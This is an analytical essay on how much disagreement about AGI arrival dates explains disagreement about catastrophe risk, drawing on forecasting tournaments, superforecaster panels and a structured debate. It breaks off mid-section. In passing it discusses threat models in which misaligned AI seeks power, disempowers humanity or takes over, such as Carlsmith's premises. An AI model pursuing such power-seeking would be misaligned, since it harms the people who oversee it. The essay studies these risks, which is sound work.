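# How far disagreement about when advanced AI arrives explains disagreement about the risk of catastrophe

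## How an arrival date enters a catastrophe estimate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers expect it within a few years, while others doubt that anyone will build it this century. Researchers also disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and their disagreement about dates may explain much of this disagreement about risk. Someone who thinks AGI will probably not arrive before 2100 has reason to think an AI catastrophe before then is unlikely, however dangerous they think AGI would be.

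### The terms

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI, or another named level of AI, will arrive. It might put 10% on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with the rest on later dates or never. People often report only the median year, but the median alone does not give the chance of arrival by any other date.

A catastrophe probability, informally "p(doom)", is a person's probability that AI causes a specified disaster by a specified date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment among the disasters people mean. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, with individual answers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible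 civilizational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in prosperity but lose all influence over where civilization goes. Two people who both expect humanity to survive but be permanently disempowered will report very different numbers if one is estimating extinction and the other disempowerment.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the worry about AGI is that alignment will fail and a capable system with the wrong objectives will seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, or given that it arrives in a stated period.

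Definitions of AGI vary as well. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, described it as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a somewhat higher bar with "transformative AI", meaning machines that outperform humans at every economically valuable task, and note that some prominent voices already consider AGI to be here. The definition used can change a forecast substantially. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey, conducted after a 2022 tournament, of 78 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% when AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace human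 labor or transform the world as deeply, but 3.8% when the question instead required a year of economic growth above 15%.

### The sum over arrival periods

To get from a timeline to a catastrophe probability, divide the time before the deadline T into periods, multiply the chance of arrival in each period by the conditional risk for that period, and add up the results:

P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(arrival in period i) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in period i)

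In the table below, two people share the same conditional risks and differ only in when they expect AGI. The numbers are invented.

| Arrival period | Conditional risk (both) | Early timeline | Late timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 2036–2060 | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| 2061–2100 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Not by 2100 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | | 11.8% | 7.1% |

The early timeline gives a risk estimate 1.66 times as high as the late one. On a log scale, about half of that gap exists because the late timeline leaves a larger chance that AGI won't arrive by the deadline. The other half exists because, if AGI does arrive by then, the late timeline makes it more likely to arrive in the safer periods.

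Most published estimates use a single period instead of several. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it. Carlsmith gave that premise 65% and all six together about 5%, which implies a risk of roughly 8% if the first premise holds. Growiec and Prettner use a probability tree whose first branch is arrival within a set period (p₁). The later branches are AI taking over key decisions (p₂), misalignment at takeover (p₃), and, if the system starts out aligned, a later failure to correct its goals (p₄). Their total is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, so the arrival probability multiplies everything else.

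Quite different beliefs can produce similar totals. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, every branch has a probability of 50%, and the total is 19%. In another, arrival is certain but takeover and misalignment are less likely, and the total is 20%. The two economists chose these probabilities themselves, and they knew of no experts who had stated the four separately.

The formula also leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe without AGI. Growiec and Prettner set that risk to zero, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people could do severe harm with fairly limited systems, and that such systems could already be hard to control if widely deployed. The omission matters most for people who think AGI is unlikely, since the formula assigns no AI risk to the futures they consider most probable.

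### Three ways that dates and danger can go together

The simplest way an arrival date affects the estimate is through exposure. If catastrophe can strike in any year after AGI arrives, an earlier arrival puts more dangerous years before the deadline. Suppose two people agree that the chance is 0.5% in each year after arrival. The one who expects AGI in 2035 gets a 28% risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the one who expects it in 2080 gets about 10%. The difference comes entirely from the arrival date, so their estimates would match if they were asked about the first 50 years after arrival instead.

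How much the length of exposure matters depends on the kind of risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts, and step risks, which spike around a single event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk because the AI either causes a catastrophe soon or is aligned and prevents later ones. On that view, extra years before the deadline add almost no risk. In Growiec and Prettner's fourth branch, however, a system that was aligned at first could still go wrong decades later, so extra years would add risk.

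Early arrival also makes AGI itself more dangerous, because it leaves less time to prepare. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That gives 40% for arrival in 2032 and 20% for 2052. McAleese was content to be right within an order of magnitude, so a decade of delay could lower the risk by only one percentage point or remove it entirely. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying idea as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap can still be safe if the existing safeguards have enough margin. Some forecasters have since given separate risk estimates for different arrival periods, and modelers have tried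 to derive the decline in risk from assumptions about research.

Or a third belief could drive both answers. Someone who thinks that present methods lead directly to autonomous agents with their own objectives may expect AGI soon and also expect to lose control of it. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 survey by Field that found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low p(doom), and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. If a belief of that kind fully explains the link, early dates and high risk estimates will appear together in any survey, but persuading people to change their dates won't change their risk estimates.

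Arrival dates and risk estimates would correlate across people in the same way whether the gap in risk estimates came from exposure, preparation or a belief about the nature of AI. Asking both sides to assume the same arrival date and estimate the risk of catastrophe given that date is more informative. The gap should shrink if it came from exposure or preparation, but mostly remain if it came from a belief about the nature of AI. The test is imperfect because a person who expects AGI in 2080 and agrees to imagine it in 2030 must also imagine that something close to present methods was enough, which may change their view of how the system would behave.

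### Splitting a gap between two people

Suppose forecaster A gives a 90% probability that advanced AI arrives by 2100 and a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does (the conditional risk). A's overall probability of catastrophe is then 36%. Forecaster B gives 60% and 2%, so B's overall probability is 1.2%. A's estimate is 30 times B's because A's arrival probability is 1.5 times B's and A's conditional risk is 20 times B's. Logarithms turn this product into a sum: ln 30 = ln 1.5 + ln 20, or 3.40 = 0.41 + 3.00 after rounding. Different timelines therefore account for about 12% of the gap on a log scale (the arrival component). The other 88% (the conditional component) would remain if both forecasters gave the same probability of arrival.

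One can also swap a figure between the two estimates. Replacing B's 60% with A's 90% raises B's estimate from 1.2% to 1.8%, which closes 0.6 of the 34.8 percentage points between them. The reverse swap appears to matter much more, because it lowers A's estimate by 12 points, from 36% to 24%.

Mei and Lin (2026) explain the discrepancy in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, which deals with bank loan losses. In their simplest example, a model predicts that a firm will sell 16 units at $2 each, but the firm sells 10 at $1. The revenue forecast is $22 too high, and the price error accounts for $16 of that if price is corrected first, or $10 if volume is. The $6 difference comes from the interaction between the two errors. In the gap between A and B, 0.6 points come from arrival alone, 22.8 from conditional risk alone, and 11.4 only because A is higher on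 both. Mei and Lin recommend averaging each component's share over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. They also show how to convert log shares back into the original units.

| Method | Points due to arrival (of 34.8) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A's arrival figure in B's estimate | 0.6 | 2% |
| B's arrival figure in A's estimate | 12.0 | 34% |
| Average of the two swaps | 6.3 | 18% |
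| Log split | 4.1 | 12% |

A move from 20% to 40% is twenty times as large as a move from 1% to 2% in percentage points, but the same size in logs. Percentage points are suited to measuring how much someone's total risk estimate would change if they adopted a new timeline. Logs work better for explaining why one person's estimate is 30 times another's, but they are undefined when someone answers zero. When two estimates nearly match for different reasons, logs also give meaningless figures for how much each reason contributes to the gap.

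Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, advise always reporting the swap in both directions, because the choice of direction can change the size of a result or even reverse it. In one group of intensive-care patients, differences in condition at admission seemed to raise men's mortality relative to women's when women were the reference group, and to lower it slightly when men were, although the second result was not statistically significant. The same kind of reversal can occur when a catastrophe estimate is a sum over periods, though not when it is a plain product of two probabilities. Suppose A thinks early arrival is more dangerous, while B thinks late arrival is, perhaps because a slowdown would build up an overhang of unused computing power that lets capabilities jump once the slowdown ends. A's early timeline then raises A's estimate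 but would lower B's.

Whatever the method, the probability of arrival cannot exceed 100%. If two people both put it at 60% or more, their arrival figures can differ by a factor of at most 1.67 (1/0.6). For their catastrophe estimates to differ thirtyfold, their estimates of conditional risk must differ by a factor of at least 18. The same limit applies when one person revises an estimate. Carlsmith raised his estimate of catastrophe from 5% to over 10% in May 2022. Raising the arrival premise from 65% to 100% would have brought it only to about 8%, so he must have raised the probability of some later premises.

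The ceiling applies only to the chance that AGI arrives before the deadline. When conditional risk falls steeply with time, as in the first table, two people can agree on the chance of arrival by 2100 and still differ a good deal on the risk of catastrophe because one expects AGI in the 2030s and the other in the 2090s. A stricter definition of AGI can also push someone's chance of arrival below 60%. B's 1.2% could come from a 60% chance of AGI with a 2% conditional risk, or from a 6% chance of something far more powerful with a 20% conditional risk. If A gave that stronger system an 80% chance of arrival and a 45% conditional risk, A's total would still be 36%, but arrival would account for about 76% of the log gap instead of 12%.

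### Why the deadline matters

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ proportionally more for near dates than for distant ones, since even people who expect slow progress usually allow that AGI may arrive within several decades. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of the chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI specialists, only five of whom answered, gave 9%, 46% and 87%. The specialists' figure was nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, 2.2 times for 2050, and less than 1.2 times for 2100.

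If A and B had answered for 2035, with arrival probabilities of 50% and 5% and the same conditional risks as before, their totals would have been 20% and 0.1%. Arrival would then account for a factor of 10 in the 200-fold gap, or 43% of the gap on a log scale, compared with 12% for 2100. For near deadlines, the factor from arrival can be even larger. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the chances of a series of necessary steps in software, hardware and politics and gets 0.4%. According to Open Philanthropy, the panel for the contest the paper was entered in held views from about 10% to about 45% on arrival by 2043, so the paper and the panel differed by a factor of between 25 and more than 100 on arrival alone. The panel's views on the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%.

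A single forecaster's probability of catastrophe can also change with the deadline. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker that has since closed, put the probability of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and the probability of an existential catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. If that 15% held for every arrival date and the catastrophe followed quickly, the fund's probability of catastrophe would be 3% by 2043 and 9% by 2100, even though it thought AGI was equally dangerous in both cases.

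## Forecasting tournaments: splitting the gap between superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants, including superforecasters and AI specialists. In a survey afterward, participants estimated the risk of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Comparing these estimates with the ones the same people gave without that assumption gives a rough measure of how much of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates comes from their different timelines.

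### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, which the organizers later merged. In the last stage, they read other teams' forecasts and could revise their own. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in all, but gives the medians on AI risk for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for deadlines after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. The idea is that if a careful group's answers tend to be close to the truth, the best way to predict them is to work out the truth. However, this method did not directly reward participants' own long-run forecasts, which are the basis of the headline results.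 Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described those forecasts as unincentivized in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024 as *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves. In the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though that group included only five experts. This pattern is hard to interpret because superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. Superforecasters are also a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so familiarity could explain the result.

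### The gap at different deadlines

Across all participants, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction (or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for the lesser disaster. One reason for the difference may be that some participants doubted AI could kill almost everyone. Team write-ups mention the difficult logistics, and the millions of people who live so remotely that an AI would have little reason to spend resources on killing them.

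According to Karger, superforecasters' first private forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and experts' was 6%. Over four months of discussion, the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, mostly because the experts lowered their forecasts. The experts' forecast was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

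The gap is much larger for near deadlines, as one would expect if the groups disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The table below shows the extinction forecasts alongside the same tournament's forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Deadline | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Ratio | Ratio for AGI | Arrival's share of the log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
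| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 9 | 41% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 1.2 | 7% |

On these numbers, timelines explain much of the disagreement about risk this decade but very little of it about risk this century. But only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and the calculation treats AGI in 2035 and AGI in 2095 as equally dangerous. The follow-up survey is better evidence because its respondents estimated the conditional risk directly.

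### The follow-up survey

The institute surveyed participants between November 2022 and February 2023, and 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions. The first row below gives these respondents' earlier tournament forecasts, so it differs from the medians for all participants. The last column shows how much of the original gap remains, measured on a log scale.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Log gap remaining |
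|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 100% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 | 82% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 50% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 39% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 23% |

When both groups assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the ratio between their risk estimates falls from 8.9 to 6. In natural logs, the gap shrinks by about 18%, from 2.18 to 1.79. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, while the experts tripled theirs. The superforecasters' estimate rose more because they had thought AGI by 2070 less likely.

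Hadshar reports that the survey's median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20% among AI experts and 13% among superforecasters. The experts' median is 1.54 times as high, a difference equal to 20% of the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts on a log scale. This is close to the 18% of the gap that disappeared when both groups assumed AGI.

Multiplying each group's chance of AGI by 2070 by its conditional risk gives 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts. Each product is roughly 60% of that group's total risk from AI. The rest comes from futures in which AGI arrives after 2070 or AI causes extinction without it. Disagreement about when AGI arrives accounts for little of the gap between the groups, whichever group's estimate is changed. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their total would rise from 0.225% to about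 0.29%, closing 3.5% of the gap in percentage points. If the experts adopted the superforecasters' 13%, their total would fall from 2% to 1.65%, closing 20% of the gap.

In percentage points, however, the gap between the groups grows from 1.8 to 5 when both assume AGI, because the higher estimate rises more.

### Transformative AI and the longer horizon

If both groups instead assume transformative AI, which the survey defined by a year of economic growth above 15%, only half of the log gap remains, which would give timelines a much larger role. But the answers about transformative AI are not very coherent. The 23 AI experts gave a median of 15% for transformative AI by 2070, but a median of 5% when asked, without that label, whether growth would pass the same threshold by 2100, even though an event can't become less likely with 30 more years to happen. The superforecasters were slightly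 inconsistent in the same direction, at 3.8% and 3%. Respondents seem to have taken "transformative AI" to mean something looser than a growth rate.

The condition also covers too little of the risk to be a good guide to the whole. Multiplying through again gives 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.45% for experts, about a fifth of each group's total, so both groups saw most of the risk in futures without a growth explosion by 2070. For these reasons the AGI version deserves more weight, though the difference between 82% and 50% shows that the answer depends heavily on the definition.

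The two groups look closest in their forecasts for 2200, where the ratio falls to 2.3. But those forecasts (3% and 7%) differ from the original ones for 2100 (0.225% and 2%) both in assuming AGI and in allowing another century for extinction to happen. Isolating the effect of assuming AGI would require each group's forecast for 2200 without that assumption, which the survey did not ask for. Comparing the two AGI rows does isolate the effect of the longer horizon. The extra century closes 43% of the original log gap, more than twice as much as assuming AGI did.

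Superforecasters seem to expect the risk to build up for as long as AGI exists, while experts seem to expect most of it soon after AGI arrives. Suppose superforecasters who assume AGI by 2070 picture it arriving around 2060. Their 1% risk by 2100 then covers 40 years, and the same yearly risk continued to 2200 would come to about 3.5%, close to the 3% they gave. If the experts picture AGI around 2045, their 6% covers 55 years, and the same calculation gives 16% by 2200, but they answered 7%. Some of the disagreement about risk by 2100, given AGI by 2070, may therefore be about how quickly things go wrong after AGI arrives. In a 2023 debate, skeptics and concerned experts explored this over a much longer horizon.

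### Weaknesses of the split

With so few AI experts, one or two people changing their minds can move the median a long way. A median of 4% instead of 6% would make the share of the log gap remaining under AGI 63%, and a median of 8% would make it 95%. The expert sample also varies slightly between rows, with 21 people for the unconditional figure and 23 for the conditional ones.

These figures are also all group medians. The forecaster who gives the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another, so the split does not describe any actual forecaster. A group in which some people doubt that AGI is coming and others expect it but think it harmless could have the same medians as a group in which everyone holds moderate views on both questions.

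The wording also changed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI, without specifying a cause. Anyone who read the survey question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. The conditional medians of 1% and 6% happen to match the tournament estimates of the superforecasters and the full set of experts, respectively, for extinction by 2100 from any cause. Some of the rise from 0.225% to 1% could therefore come from the broader question. The effect on the superforecasters may be small, since their estimates for extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09%. It is hard to be sure, though, because their estimate for all causes was higher than the sum of their estimates for individual causes.

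Forecasters who assume AGI "by 2070" can still expect it at different times. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046, and the tournament defined advanced AI by a list of tests that included a two-hour adversarial Turing test. If both groups kept roughly those dates in mind, the experts were considering more years of exposure before 2100, and perhaps a world with less time to prepare. If the dates are again set at 2045 and 2060 and risk accumulates evenly, the extra years would make the experts' figure about 1.4 times as high. Removing this effect would lower the remaining share of the log gap from 82% to about 67%. Adjusting for any difference in preparation would lower it further, but the survey has no data for estimating by how much.

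Finally, people may be bad at choosing between small probabilities. Karger described a separate survey in which members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. After the same people saw the known odds of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million, though some may have just picked the lowest number offered. The organizers had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knows whether their estimates of 0.225% and 1% would also change. A log split is especially sensitive to such changes because it depends on the ratios between small numbers.

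### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters, ran a similar exercise with Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument for catastrophe by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Superforecasters reviewed the argument separately in September 2022, then discussed it on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023.

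| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning, power-aware AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
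| This grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 8.0 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive, yet their estimate of the overall risk was a fifth of his. The arrival component of the gap is therefore negative. With Carlsmith's 65% in place of their 80%, their total would have been about 0.8% and the gap slightly wider. They were also more pessimistic about alignment. Multiplying the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, so they thought the world was about twice as likely to reach the point where dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones. Their lower total comes from their estimates of what happens next, especially whether people would fail to contain the damage. The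 last premise is largely an ethical judgment about what counts as a catastrophe, so some of the gap isn't a disagreement about the future.

The six medians multiply to only about 0.2%, while the superforecasters' median for the overall question was 1%, which illustrates the problem with splitting medians. However, Good Judgment also published the individual first-round forecasts, which 21 people made before discussing the questions. Seven of them put the first premise below 50%, and all seven gave an overall risk of 0.5% or less. Nine put it at 80% or higher, but their overall estimates ranged from less than 0.00001% to 15%, and one answered "20% or around 0%". Everyone who clearly gave an overall risk of 5% or more had put the first premise at 60% or higher. In this small group, expecting the technology was nearly necessary for a high risk estimate but far from sufficient.

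The same superforecasters gave a much lower figure, 40%, for AGI by 2070, along with 12% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Carlsmith's first premise requires only AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or strategy. AGI suggests much greater breadth, so 80% and 40% can both be right, although a gap that large is surprising. A comparison based only on the AGI question would have made the superforecasters seem to expect slower progress than Carlsmith did.

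These superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's prospects by 2200. Combined with their 40% chance of AGI by 2070, this implies a risk of at least 2.4%. That is higher than the 1% they gave on Carlsmith's argument, partly because it covers another 130 years. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, about a third of this panel's estimate. Differences in the definition of AGI, the panels' members and the dates of the forecasts could all have contributed.

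### The first scores

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Three of the four AI questions below concern benchmark scores. The fourth concerns a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

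| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is a reason to think the superforecasters' timelines were too long in 2022. By their own conditional answers, though, correcting those timelines would not close the gap between the two groups. Even if the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median risk estimate would rise only to 1%, which is half of the experts' ordinary estimate and a sixth of the experts' estimate given AGI. A superforecaster might also decide that AI arriving so quickly is more dangerous, but the scores don't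 show whether that would be correct, because they concern how fast capabilities grew. Most of the disagreement is about what capable systems would do and how well people would respond.

Although the experts were more accurate on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

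The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. This doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally likely to be right, because the accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and so are a weak measure of anyone's understanding of AI. Karger had also expected an unclear result before the scores came in. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes were unlikely to favor either group.

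Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for that pattern. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues argue that this fits people who seek evidence for what they already believe, and who do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. But someone who expects danger only once AI passes a certain level of ability would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

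The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. It includes whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists.

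## A structured debate: agreement on AGI, disagreement on what follows

After the 2022 tournament, some critics suspected that the two sides had failed to converge because they had barely engaged with each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, paying 22 people to debate AI risk for eight weeks. Eleven were skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to give more than 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

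*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants' views hardly changed. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public rather than anything the skeptics had told them. In a closing survey, each side summarized the other's main arguments fairly well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

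The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people live on under AI rule would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of the risk from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI takeover might leave humanity alive for some time.

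### Arrival and dominance

Both groups thought AGI would probably arrive this century, and the skeptics were slightly more confident of this than the concerned group. Their forecasts were for "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI developed by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
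| Powerful AI developed by 2100 but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| A year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

If "timeline" means the chance that AGI arrives by 2100, timelines explain none of the 167-fold gap in the last row. Excluding futures in which nobody deploys the technology widely lowers that chance to roughly 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned. That difference would account for only about 4% of the gap on a log scale.

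But the two groups' forecasts of when AI would become dominant differed by four centuries. Dominance meant AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. Three skeptics answered "never". In follow-up calls, skeptics explained why dominance might come so long after powerful AI. They said self-driving cars had shown how long the last few difficult cases can take, and that the remaining 5% of cognitive work might include many important tasks. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its cognitive ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Some expected AI to remain a tool or to merge gradually with humanity.

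The survey did not ask for the chance that AI becomes dominant by 2100, so any estimate of how much of the gap this explains depends on an assumption. If the yearly chance of dominance were constant from 2023 and added up to 50% by each group's median date, the chance by 2100 would be about 12% for the skeptics and 91% for the concerned, and the difference would explain 40% of the log gap. If the skeptics thought dominance needed a long build-up and gave it only a 1% chance by 2100, the difference would explain 88%. On either assumption, the date of dominance explains far more of the gap than the date of AGI.

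That difference is only partly a disagreement about speed. Whether AI becomes dominant depends partly on whether people keep control of it, and much of the two groups' disagreement about the risk given AGI is about the same question. A skeptic who moved their date for AI dominance from 2450 to 2045 would have accepted a large part of the concerned group's case, although some participants did not consider AI dominance a bad outcome.

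The groups may also have expected powerful AI at different times within the century. Participants didn't forecast a year, but their forecasts of explosive growth by 2070 suggest a large difference in timing. Assuming such growth would occur, the median risk was 0.5% for skeptics and 26% for the concerned. About three-quarters of the gap between the groups, measured on a log scale, remains under that assumption, compared with half under a similar condition in the tournament's follow-up survey.

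### Harm over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in the median country's average life evaluation to below 4 out of 10. (The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

| When one of these outcomes first occurs because of AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
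|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the median skeptic put the chance of severe harm at 30% and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the result as evidence that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. This is a weaker claim than saying that the two sides mostly agree about the danger and disagree about when it will come.

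The table partly supports that conclusion. The concerned group placed nearly all of the risk before 2100, as one would expect if the danger peaks when AI overtakes humans. The skeptics' figures work out to roughly 0.1% a year this century, slightly more next century, and about 0.03% a year after that. One skeptic said that a forecast for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would be substantially different, because AGI, its misalignment and any attempt to kill everyone would each take time.

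But the thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the deadline. Broadening the outcome while keeping the deadline at 2100 reduces the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6, which removes 70% of the gap on a log scale. Extending the deadline by another nine centuries reduces the ratio to 1.3, which removes another 24%. In percentage points, however, only the longer deadline narrows the gap. Broadening the outcome widens it from about 20 points to 27, and extending the deadline then reduces it to 10.

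The groups also had different harms in mind. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable before 2100, for example through a surveillance state, and a 2.5% chance that AI would do so without human direction. Their medians for the three kinds of AI-caused extinction add up to less than 0.1%, while the concerned group's add up to 15.5%. The disagreement went beyond whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

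The survey did not break down the risk after 2100 by outcome. If extinction made up the same small share of the skeptics' total risk as it did before 2100, their thousand-year risk of extinction from AI would be around 0.2%, and the agreement would mostly be about lesser harms. If they thought extinction would become much more likely once AI was dominant, the disagreement could be largely about timing.

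### Looking for questions that would settle it

Participants spent much of the project looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions and allotted ten minutes for forecasting each one, and an hour each for a few. For each crux C, each participant estimated its probability and the probability of existential catastrophe (U) if it came true. Those two estimates and the participant's overall forecast of U imply the probability of U if C does not come true.

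The first measure, value of information, is how much a person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happened:

Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

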